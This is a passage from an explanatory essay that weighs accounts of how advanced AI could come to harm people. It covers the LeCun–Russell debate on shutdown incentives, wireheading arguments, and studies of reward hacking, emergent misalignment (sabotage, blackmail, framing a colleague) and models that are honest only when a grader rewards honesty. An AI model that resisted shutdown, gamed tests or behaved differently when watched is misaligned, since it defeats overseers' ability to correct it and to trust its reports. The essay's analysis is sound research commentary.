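In the contempt version, the AI looks down on people because it thinks intelligence determines how much a being matters. People have held this view about one another. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that those who can foresee with the mind are natural rulers, and those who can only do the work with their bodies are natural slaves. An AI that learns from human writing might absorb this belief, but it would then have learned it from people rather than from discovering how intelligent it was.

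In the domination version, the AI wants to rule as an end in itself. It doesn't have to think badly of the people it rules, and it might look after them as well as people look after family pets, to use Wozniak's comparison.

In the indifference version, the AI wants something else and people are in the way, like the ants in Elon Musk's story about the road crew. A commenter under *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a better comparison, because people who poison the ants in their homes, unlike the road crew, kill them on purpose. They have no instinct to do it, and most of them probably take no pleasure in it, but they do it quite effectively.

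Only the indifference version resembles a threat model from AI safety research. It fits instrumental convergence because the AI seeks power only as a means to its goal. In this version, superiority affects the AI's chances of success, not its motive. An AI with a goal that people would block has to estimate whether it would win. If it discovers that it is stronger than they are, its behaviour could change suddenly even though its goal stays the same.

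The versions also predict different behaviour, so developers could test them against each other. An AI that wants to rule would try to gain control even when control doesn't help with its task, while an indifferent AI would do so only when it helps. A contemptuous AI would treat people worse the less intelligent it thinks they are. A tester could check this by giving it the same conflict of interest with a physicist and with a small child.

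Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told a University of Toronto conference in 2023 that the historical record has "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* This is a fair point against the idea that AI would exterminate people out of contempt, but the record looks much worse if it includes exterminations that nobody intended. European explorers first described Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, in 1741. Hunters killed the animals for meat, not because they were less intelligent, and the last known one was dead by 1768.

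### Warnings from Musk and Hinton

Musk gave the best-known warning of this kind in October 2014, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Musk was calling for regulatory oversight, and his point was that developers were too confident that they could control what they were building, though the malice of demons in such stories makes it easy to hear a prediction that AI will hate people. By 2018 he was using the anthill comparison, in which AI barely notices people and does not hate them, so the two images conflict if taken literally.

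Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are more about power than motive. In May 2023, he placed himself "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk" and said the risk was close enough to need hard work immediately, but he called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023). In a CNN interview that month, he said that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October 2026 in calling for a global body to contain AI.

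Hinton's observation about control doesn't depend on the more intelligent party being proud or cruel. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the examples come from one species, and humans owe their position to language, tools and large-scale cooperation as well as to individual intelligence. An AI system could have all those advantages too, and copies of the same system might cooperate more easily than people do.

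### An evolved drive that machines never acquired

The best-known reply from a technologist is that superiority and the wish to dominate have different origins. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made this argument in September 2019 in *Scientific American*'s *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal.
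2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals. It gave them an instinct to survive, and it gave some social species a drive to dominate.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve these instincts.
4. An AI will therefore serve whatever goals its makers choose, and will not try to take over of its own accord.

LeCun and Zador think people confuse intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our often violent primate ancestors. They point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Since both sexes are intelligent, intelligence can't explain the difference, and they suggest that testosterone predicts dominance better. LeCun was still making the argument in February 2026, when he told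 a conference in India that machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them", which he said engineers would not do (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026).

This argument is a strong reply to the contempt and domination versions. Its first premise, that intelligence doesn't determine goals, is also very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom used to argue that superintelligence could be dangerous. LeCun and Zador conclude that engineers can give a machine safe goals, while Bostrom concludes that if engineers fail to do so, the machine's intelligence won't correct its goals.

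The third premise is open to challenge. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition among companies and militaries already subjects AI systems to something like natural selection. Systems vary, developers copy the successful ones and abandon the rest, and selfish traits could spread if they helped a system survive. But much depends on who does the selecting. Thousands of years of selection made dogs tamer than the wolves they descend from because people chose which ones to breed. Developers who discard disobedient models are selecting in a similar way. Hendrycks's worry would become much more serious if systems could spread without their developers choosing them, for example by copying themselves to unmonitored computers.

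The argument has a larger gap between its third premise and its conclusion. LeCun and Zador consider two sources of a motive, evolution and deliberate design, but leave out planning. A machine that doesn't value power for its own sake could still seek it as a means to another goal, much as the taxpayers in Bostrom's example file their returns without any drive to do so.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry tries to close this gap by distinguishing two kinds of goal. Evolved creatures have fixed drives that persist in every situation, including a deep impulse to preserve themselves, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. The distinction is helpful because a system with a small task and a short horizon gains little from power. But customers will pay for systems that handle large tasks over long periods, and such tasks give a system more reasons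 to seek resources and avoid interruption.

### Orangutans and clever staff

One of LeCun's two main examples is the orangutan, which is among the most intelligent animals but lives mostly alone and shows little interest in ruling other orangutans. In a Facebook discussion of the 2019 article, he used orangutans to argue against instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. If that were true, he asked, why don't clever solitary animals seek power?

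An orangutan gains almost nothing from power over other orangutans. It eats fruit scattered across a forest, which it can't store or sell, and a subordinate would be one more animal eating from the same trees. Males do fight when winning gives them access to females. Orangutans' lack of interest in power is therefore compatible with instrumental convergence. The example shows that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not what a planner will do when control would help it reach its goals.

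Orangutans also show that people can endanger a less intelligent species without wanting to rule it. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. Loggers and planters cleared their forests for timber and palm oil, and people also hunted them for food or killed them to protect crops.

As a second example, LeCun, then at Meta, pointed out in posts quoted by Futurism that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. In another post, reported by The Decoder, he added that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate society.

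LeCun is right that people often work for bosses who are less capable than they are, but the reasons this works might not apply to a machine. A finance director may be much better with numbers than the chief executive, but needs a salary, fears prison, and has colleagues who would notice missing money. The gap in ability is also small enough that the chief executive can hire an auditor and understand the report. A machine might need no salary and fear no prison, and its work might be too complex for any human auditor to follow. LeCun's answer is to build AI assistants with a drive to submit, but in proposing this he concedes that safety has to come from something other than the office hierarchy.

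*Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* observes that dictators often begin as trusted subordinates. In 751, for example, Pepin the Short, the chief official of the Frankish king Childeric III, sent the king to a monastery and took his throne. His case shows that a ruler who depends on a more capable servant can lose the ability to dismiss him. But Pepin may have had an ordinary human appetite for power, so his case doesn't show that a machine without one would also take power.

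### The coffee robot

The same 2019 Facebook discussion included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on AI safety, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell's example was a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

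If the chance of shutdown is *p* and the coffee is worth 1, the robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, and the robot needs no hatred, testosterone or survival instinct to choose it.

LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. A car without brakes would also kill people, he said, but engineers include brakes. The example can accommodate this reply. Suppose *p* is 5%, and the designers subtract 1 from the reward if the robot harms the human:

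| The robot's choice | Expected reward for coffee alone | Expected reward with the penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Switch off the human | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Block its own off switch | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty works as LeCun intended, because the robot no longer has a reason to attack anyone, but the robot now blocks its off switch. Zador had suggested, as reassurance, that an all-powerful robot could protect its switch with a force field instead of killing people. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Designers could add another penalty for blocking the switch, and then look for the next loophole. LeCun and Russell disagree about whether people would find the important loopholes in time.

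Zador also objected that attacking people is risky because they would fight back. Let *q* be the chance that an attack fails and the robot loses its coffee. If harm carries no penalty, attacking has an expected value of 1 − *q*, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is smaller than *p*. A weak robot faces a large *q*, so it doesn't attack. As robots become more capable, *q* falls and may drop below *p*. Zador's objection is therefore correct for weak robots but may not hold for more capable ones. A robot that learned that *q* had become small would, in a sense, have discovered that it is superior.

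LeCun also said that the robot would stop trying to survive once it had delivered the coffee, so its owner could then turn it off. This is true of tasks that end, but running a company or defending a network has no natural end. He proposed a second machine, built only to neutralise a dangerous one, and claimed that specialised machines always beat general ones. AlphaZero is a counterexample, since its method beat Stockfish, a specialised chess program, and also mastered shogi and Go. A guardian machine could still be useful, but its designers would have to get its objective right too.

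LeCun's most important reply was that people can correct a bad objective once they notice the harm. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks on its feed and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own case, since a company full of capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were partly right, since the engineers did make the mistake and were able to correct it. But a feed-ranking program cannot foresee a correction and plan to prevent it. LeCun wrote that perhaps he and Russell disagreed about the risk of producing powerful systems with badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable objectives". Instrumental convergence is an attempt to explain that "somehow", since it implies that a planner has a reason to protect its current goal.

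Russell's case also had gaps. He called his point "a simple mathematical observation", which is true of the coffee robot but does not establish what real robots will do. In an earlier interview with *Vanity Fair*, he had said that a robot with any goal has a reason to preserve itself and would kill someone who threatened it on the way to the coffee. This is too strong. A large enough penalty for harm removes the reason to kill even in his example, and a robot whose goal is to be off has no reason to stay on. A trained system also may not learn the plan that is best in a mathematical model. Alexander Turner, who has proved theorems about power-seeking, complained in a review on his website, TurnTrout, that nobody in the exchange realised they should be debating how likely power-seeking is to be the best plan, given what they believed about the robot's objective, or how likely training is to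 produce power-seeking.

Russell's proposed remedy was to stop building machines that treat their objective as fixed and known. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants can treat the owner's reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is making a mistake, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown. Bengio liked this approach. It works only while the robot remains uncertain and treats the owner's behaviour as a good guide to what the owner wants, and building a capable system that reliably does both is still a research problem.

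Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's illustration, and neither side gave an estimate. Even a 0.1% chance of failure could matter, because if failure meant the death of everyone alive, the expected loss would be about eight million people. Bengio also worried that as agents become more powerful, they find it easier to exploit a flawed objective and their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to correct them.

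LeCun's best technical point in 2019 was that almost no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task with no way to find new strategies in the real world. AI agents have since weakened this point. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 LeCun dismissed worries about the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He said that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and blamed the leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the attack. But an agent that attacks another company to complete its task, with no drive to dominate anyone, is a lot like Russell's coffee robot.

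### What a cleverer agent understands

In Hinton's carbon dioxide example, the moderately intelligent agent decides to get rid of people, while the really smart one understands that nobody meant that. This seems at first to reverse the superiority argument, because the less intelligent agent is the dangerous one.

But the smarter agent has only learned what its users meant, and whether this knowledge makes it more helpful or more dangerous depends on its goal. If its goal is to carry out their intentions, it will look for a plan that leaves them alive. If its goal is only a low reading on a carbon dioxide meter, it can use the same knowledge to predict that people would object to its plan, which gives it a reason not to tell them.

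Hinton makes this distinction himself. Ma quotes him as saying that people might be safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern were their well-being, but that "at present, their main concern is not our well-being". He thinks current systems care most about achieving whatever goal people give them. This may be too pessimistic about ordinary chatbots, because developers train them on human judgments that usually reward interpreting a request as the user meant it. For example, a chatbot asked to cut emissions will suggest measures such as installing heat pumps. It is less clear whether an agent under strong pressure to succeed at a long task would still interpret requests this way.

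The moderately intelligent agent is the less believable part of the story. Current chatbots understand that a request to reduce carbon dioxide is not a request to kill everyone, and chatbots could tell the difference long before any AI could have killed everyone. To defeat eight billion people, an agent would have to predict how they would react, and an agent that could do that would almost certainly know what they had meant. The realistic danger is an agent that understands what people mean and doesn't care, as Carlsmith also argues.

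An AI that cares about people may not be safe either. Hinton thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its mission required it. A benevolent version of the carbon dioxide agent might close coal plants that elected governments had voted to keep open, and it might even be right in believing that it was better at climate policy than those governments. Such an AI would rule people for their own good, a motive missing from the contempt, domination and indifference versions. To be safe, it would have to understand that people want a good climate and also want to decide climate policy themselves.

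### Technologists who would accept being succeeded

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expects AI to surpass people and thinks they should welcome it. He gave the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
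3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI, or humans who have augmented themselves with it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. The first premise doesn't establish that nobody could prevent this. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government or a shared view of how to run the world. AI is much more profitable than refrigerants were, which would make an agreement harder to reach but doesn't show that one is impossible.

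The fourth premise is a version of the superiority explanation that gives the AI no motive. LeCun's remarks about leaders and their staff are evidence against it within human societies, while the fate of other species supports it. Sutton doesn't say how the transfer of power would happen. An AI might take power as a means to its goals, or companies and armies might give it power because those that delegated more to AI kept beating those that delegated less. In the second case, the AI would not have to want power or notice that it was superior.

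Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He thinks the universe is passing from an age of replicators, such as plants and people, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of designed things that can design others. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he recommends embracing this transition "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring or to be horrified by them. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him more open to change.

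Others in the industry agree with at least part of this. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page arguing at Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI development to aim at a "worthy successor" to humanity. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that few people hold such beliefs, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Landymore's title exaggerates, at least in Sutton's case, because Sutton states his view openly and because accepting that humanity might one day give way to something better is different from hoping that AI will kill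 everyone.

But a more intelligent successor isn't necessarily better. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could surpass people in every intellectual skill and fill the universe with nothing but digits of pi. Faggella's word "worthy" adds a condition that intelligence alone doesn't satisfy. Patel raised a similar objection to the comparison with children. Nazis were human too, he said, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. Parents don't plan every detail of a child's life, but they try to teach the child good values.

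Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. He then agreed that people should seek voluntary change rather than have it imposed on them, and called this "a very important point". This agreement is hard to reconcile with his objection to controlling AI. When Price interviewed him, Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. But people can accept succession voluntarily only if they can also refuse it, and an off switch is one way to refuse.

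## The explanation that AI becomes greedy for reward

Developers train many AI systems with a number called reward, and the word suggests a simple story about how such a system could go wrong. In this story, the AI works for reward as an employee works for wages. It comes to crave reward and then harms people, either to get more of it or to stop them from withholding it.

This story answers the five questions better than an awakening does. The trigger is that the AI discovers something else brings more reward than the intended work, and its motive is to get more reward. Beforehand, people would see the AI cheating or interfering with its scores, and they could prevent worse behavior by keeping it away from whatever assigns the scores. An AI passing up a safe chance to take unearned reward would count against the story.

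Few dated statements of this explanation come from founders or investors, and the best-known version comes from a military officer. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about a simulated drone that needed a human operator's permission to destroy missile sites. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After his team taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

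None of this happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a notice to its website on 2 June in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The thought experiment isn't clearly about greed. In the society's summary of the talk, preserved in Willison (2023), the drone attacks because the operator's refusals interfere with "its higher mission". The drone would attack the operator whether it wanted points or wanted to destroy missile sites. Attacking the tower is also a familiar loophole, since Russell's coffee robot blocked its off switch once harming people carried a penalty.

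Engineering textbooks are a more respectable source for the comparison with wages. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* describes a learner that chooses actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". An engineer who learned the subject from that sentence could reasonably conclude that a trained system wants the number to be high, but whether it does depends on how training uses the number.

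### What reward does to a model

In reinforcement learning, the usual measure of success is the discounted sum of rewards, or return:

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Each *r* is the reward at one step. The discount factor *γ* usually lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the sum.

The simplest policy-gradient methods use the return to change the model directly. The model contains adjustable numbers, *θ*, which determine the probability *π*(*a*) that it takes action *a*. After the model has tried an action, the training program makes this change:

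*θ* ← *θ* + *α* × *G* × ∇ log *π*(*a*)

The last term, ∇ log *π*(*a*), is the direction in which to move *θ* to make the action more likely, and *α* scales the step. The return also scales the step, but the model receives nothing it could keep or spend. A return of 2 moves the model twice as far as a return of 1, a return of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

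Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 when its program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. An honest solution passes 30% of the time. A shortcut, such as copying the expected answers into the program, passes 90% of the time. At first the model uses the shortcut in 10% of its attempts, so in 1,000 attempts it gets about 270 rewards from honest solutions and 90 from the shortcut.

Honest work brings in three times as much reward, yet training still favours the shortcut. If a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of cheating, and *p* is the current chance of cheating, each rewarded shortcut pushes that number up by 1 − *p* and each rewarded honest attempt pushes it down by *p*. A rare action gets a bigger push than a common one:

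| Chance of the shortcut | Push towards the shortcut | Push towards honest work | Net push towards the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 × 0.9 = 81 | 270 × 0.1 = 27 | 54 |
| 50% | 450 × 0.5 = 225 | 150 × 0.5 = 75 | 150 |
| 90% | 810 × 0.1 = 81 | 30 × 0.9 = 27 | 54 |

If the program averages the pushes over each batch of 1,000 attempts and *α* is 1, the chance of cheating rises from 10% to 90% in about 45 batches. This can happen even if the model doesn't crave reward or know that reward exists. But the model does have to try the shortcut sometimes. If *p* is exactly zero, training has no rewarded shortcuts to strengthen, so *p* stays at zero.

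Real models change in a similar way. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Before the coding training, they had trained other copies to follow written rules, including one never to game an evaluation, but those copies also learned to cheat. Rewarding them for following the rules during the coding training didn't reduce the cheating.

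### Hacking, tampering and wanting reward

The coding model in the example is reward hacking. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewriting the scoring program to always return the highest mark. A model has reward as a goal if it chooses actions because they bring reward, whatever else they achieve.

Someone watching the model can see it copy answers or edit the scoring program, but can't see why. A model that wants reward will write honest code whenever that scores best, and one that tampers may have a goal other than reward, such as keeping its scores high so that training doesn't change it.

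In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, Alexander Turner traces some of the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which used "reward hacking" for both unintended solutions and tampering. He argues that people have observed almost entirely unintended solutions. These are common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In one of its standard setups, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model.

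Tampering looks much rarer. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers tried to lead the company's model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He takes this as evidence that models don't care about the reward signal itself. The result is evidence against a strong craving for reward, but that model is two years old, and newer models are much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

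### Why an advanced agent might seize its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a related but more rigorous argument than the greed explanation. It analyses an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from its observations.

The argument is easiest to see with a cleaning robot whose owner rates each day's work on a tablet, which sends the rating to the robot as its reward. The robot can explain its past rewards by the owner's satisfaction or by the number the tablet sends. As long as the owner does the rating, both explanations fit equally well, however much the robot cleans. But the robot could test them by entering a 10 itself. If its reward is whatever the tablet sends, it will receive the 10, which shows that reward doesn't require a satisfied owner.

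Cohen and colleagues find that when people reward an agent to show they are satisfied, it could conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has an incentive to take control of how its reward is sent, a behavior researchers call wireheading.

The discounted sum shows why a robot that spends its days entering 10s on a tablet might not be harmless. Suppose the robot gives itself a reward of 1 at every step and *γ* is 0.99. If nobody ever interferes, its return is 100. If people have a chance *h* at each step of taking the tablet back for good, its expected return is 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *h*)), which is about 50 when *h* is 1% and about 91 when *h* is 0.1%. The robot therefore gains by making interference less likely, even when the risk is already small.

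In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen concludes from six assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind, planning over the long term, would cause everyone to die. According to a University of Oxford summary, the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. As in the greed story, this agent harms people to stop them withholding its reward, but it decides to by calculation and doesn't need to crave anything.

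The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do and weigh the value of experiments rationally. It can't have a strong built-in bias towards the explanation its owner intended. The experiment has to have little downside, taking over the reward has to be possible, and the agent has to be able to beat the people who try to stop it.

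Designers might be able to build an agent to which the argument doesn't apply. For example, an agent with *γ* = 0 counts only its next reward, so it gains nothing by preventing later interference. Cohen and colleagues discuss this remedy, known as myopia, and another, which is to train an agent to imitate people, but they have concerns about every remedy they consider. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also study when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward process, rather than assuming that every agent trained by reinforcement learning does.

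### Why a trained agent might not care about reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward usually shapes a system without becoming its goal. He imagines a person pressing a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later learn what the button does, but knowing this doesn't give it a reason to press the button. Doing so would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor, which a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish wouldn't want. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason, since they can predict both the pleasure and the harm to what they care about now.

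Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the person presses the button only when rubbish is in the bin, a robot that wants reward and a robot that wants tidy floors will get the same score. Goal misgeneralisation arises from the same ambiguity.

Cohen and colleagues start from this ambiguity too, but they expect the agent to settle it by experiment. Their agent is uncertain what its goal is and treats reward as evidence about that goal. Turner's robot already has a goal, which past rewards produced, so it doesn't need to investigate the button. In the same way, a person who loves their children doesn't need to investigate why evolution gave them that love.

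The two arguments concern different machines, so both could be right. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, would seize its reward, because it is defined as a reward maximiser. He thinks we can learn little from this about the systems people will actually train. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without an explicit model of their environment, such as the update described above. Developers use such methods on language models.

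Turner's essay also relied on the assumption that a system would develop its main goals before it learned about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models have since undermined that assumption, because they are trained on text about reward long before reinforcement learning begins. In the coding example, *p* doesn't start at zero. Turner concedes this in his later essay and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that a model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs pursue reward and may act it out. He still rejects the claim, which he attributes to Yoshua Bengio, that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition.

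Even if Turner is right, a robot that isn't greedy for reward could be as dangerous as a greedy one to a person who tried to take the button back. In a footnote to the 2022 essay, the researcher Quintin Pope remarks that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values.

### What else a model learns when cheating pays

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the researchers used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that models could pass by cheating, and gave them hints about how. The models learned to cheat, and then in other settings they pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training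 on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more broadly.

When the researchers changed the training instructions to present the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They made the tests wrong for 103 programming problems, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers. By the end of training, it cheated almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. In another, it was a trading assistant that could frame a human colleague to get a larger role.

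| What the model learned before or during training | Cheats after training | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about cheating, with no statement that it is acceptable | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| Instructions saying that cheating is acceptable | Yes | About the same as for models that never learned to cheat |
| Earlier training on documents presenting cheating as useful | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

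The greed explanation doesn't easily account for the first two rows. Both groups of models earned reward with the same tricks, so if getting reward this way made a model greedy and greed made it dangerous, both groups should have become dangerous. The difference seems to come from how the models interpreted their cheating. Similarly, someone who takes money from a jar labelled "help yourself" doesn't learn to think of themselves as a thief, even though a thief would take the money in the same way.

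The last row shows that the description doesn't always help. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents saying that cheating helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended this view in debate, but it misbehaved more after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. They also mention a replication in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested. Inoculation prompting does work in some setups, but developers can't yet rely on it.

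### Testing whether models follow the grader

A language model often reasons in writing before it acts, so researchers can search that writing for thoughts about reward. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company's o3 model came to reason more about rewards, graders and oversight during part of its training, before any safety training. This happened even in a test where the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test also rose, from 2% to 20.6%.

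They found no sign that the model had adopted a villainous persona, and it showed no misbehaviour on some of the evaluations from Anthropic's experiment. Such reasoning was also rare in ordinary use, where they confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. In one test, the share of samples containing it fell from 54.9% at the end of this stage of training to 2.7% at release, but they couldn't tell whether later training had removed the reasoning or only taught the model not to write it down.

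A model that writes about getting a high reward doesn't necessarily want reward. Turner points out that it might be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or imitating what it has read about AI. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader, the program that scores their work, and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too.

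Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies tend to use the marks the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents had to give someone else the opposite preference because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The tendency to side with the grader over users, leadership or European law grew across four stages of o3's training. The results changed much less across those stages when the documents set two of the others against each other.

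The researchers then repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

| Stage of o3's training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty scored well, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only when it expected a grader to reward honesty would greatly overestimate its honesty. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

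Training a model to cheat also made it follow the grader's preferences more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to alter the tests that scored them. Højmark and colleagues swapped the preferences over one feature of coding style and measured how far each model shifted towards the grader's choice. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

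The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single training run, on mostly short coding tasks, and from versions of o3 that lacked the released model's safety training. The test also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. Only the first resembles greed, while the second is closer to the researchers' account of deception during training.

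### Where the comparison with wages fails

Of the popular explanations, greed for reward is the closest to a question that researchers are trying to answer. Its usual form wrongly treats a training signal as a payment. An employer might stop a greedy worker from stealing by paying more. But if the engineers in the coding example doubled every reward, they would double the net push towards the shortcut, and the model would learn to cheat faster. If they instead improved the test so that the shortcut passed only 20% of the time, the net push would favour honest work.

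Companies usually stop rewarding a model once they finish training it, so a model that answers customers typically has no reward to gain. It could still act as if a grader were watching, because training strengthened that habit or because it wrongly believes it is still in training. This makes its behaviour harder to predict than a greedy worker's, since it depends on what the model believes about a grader that may not exist.

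Turner has said what would prove his forecast wrong. Researchers would have to show that ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a system that, when it could either get the reward or complete the task but not both, chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal. One transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected comes close to the first condition. A user asked the late version of o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that a grader would reward an even one, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user. It didn't try to alter the grader, so the episode doesn't meet Turner's second condition.

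## The explanations that AI is driven mad or badly brought up

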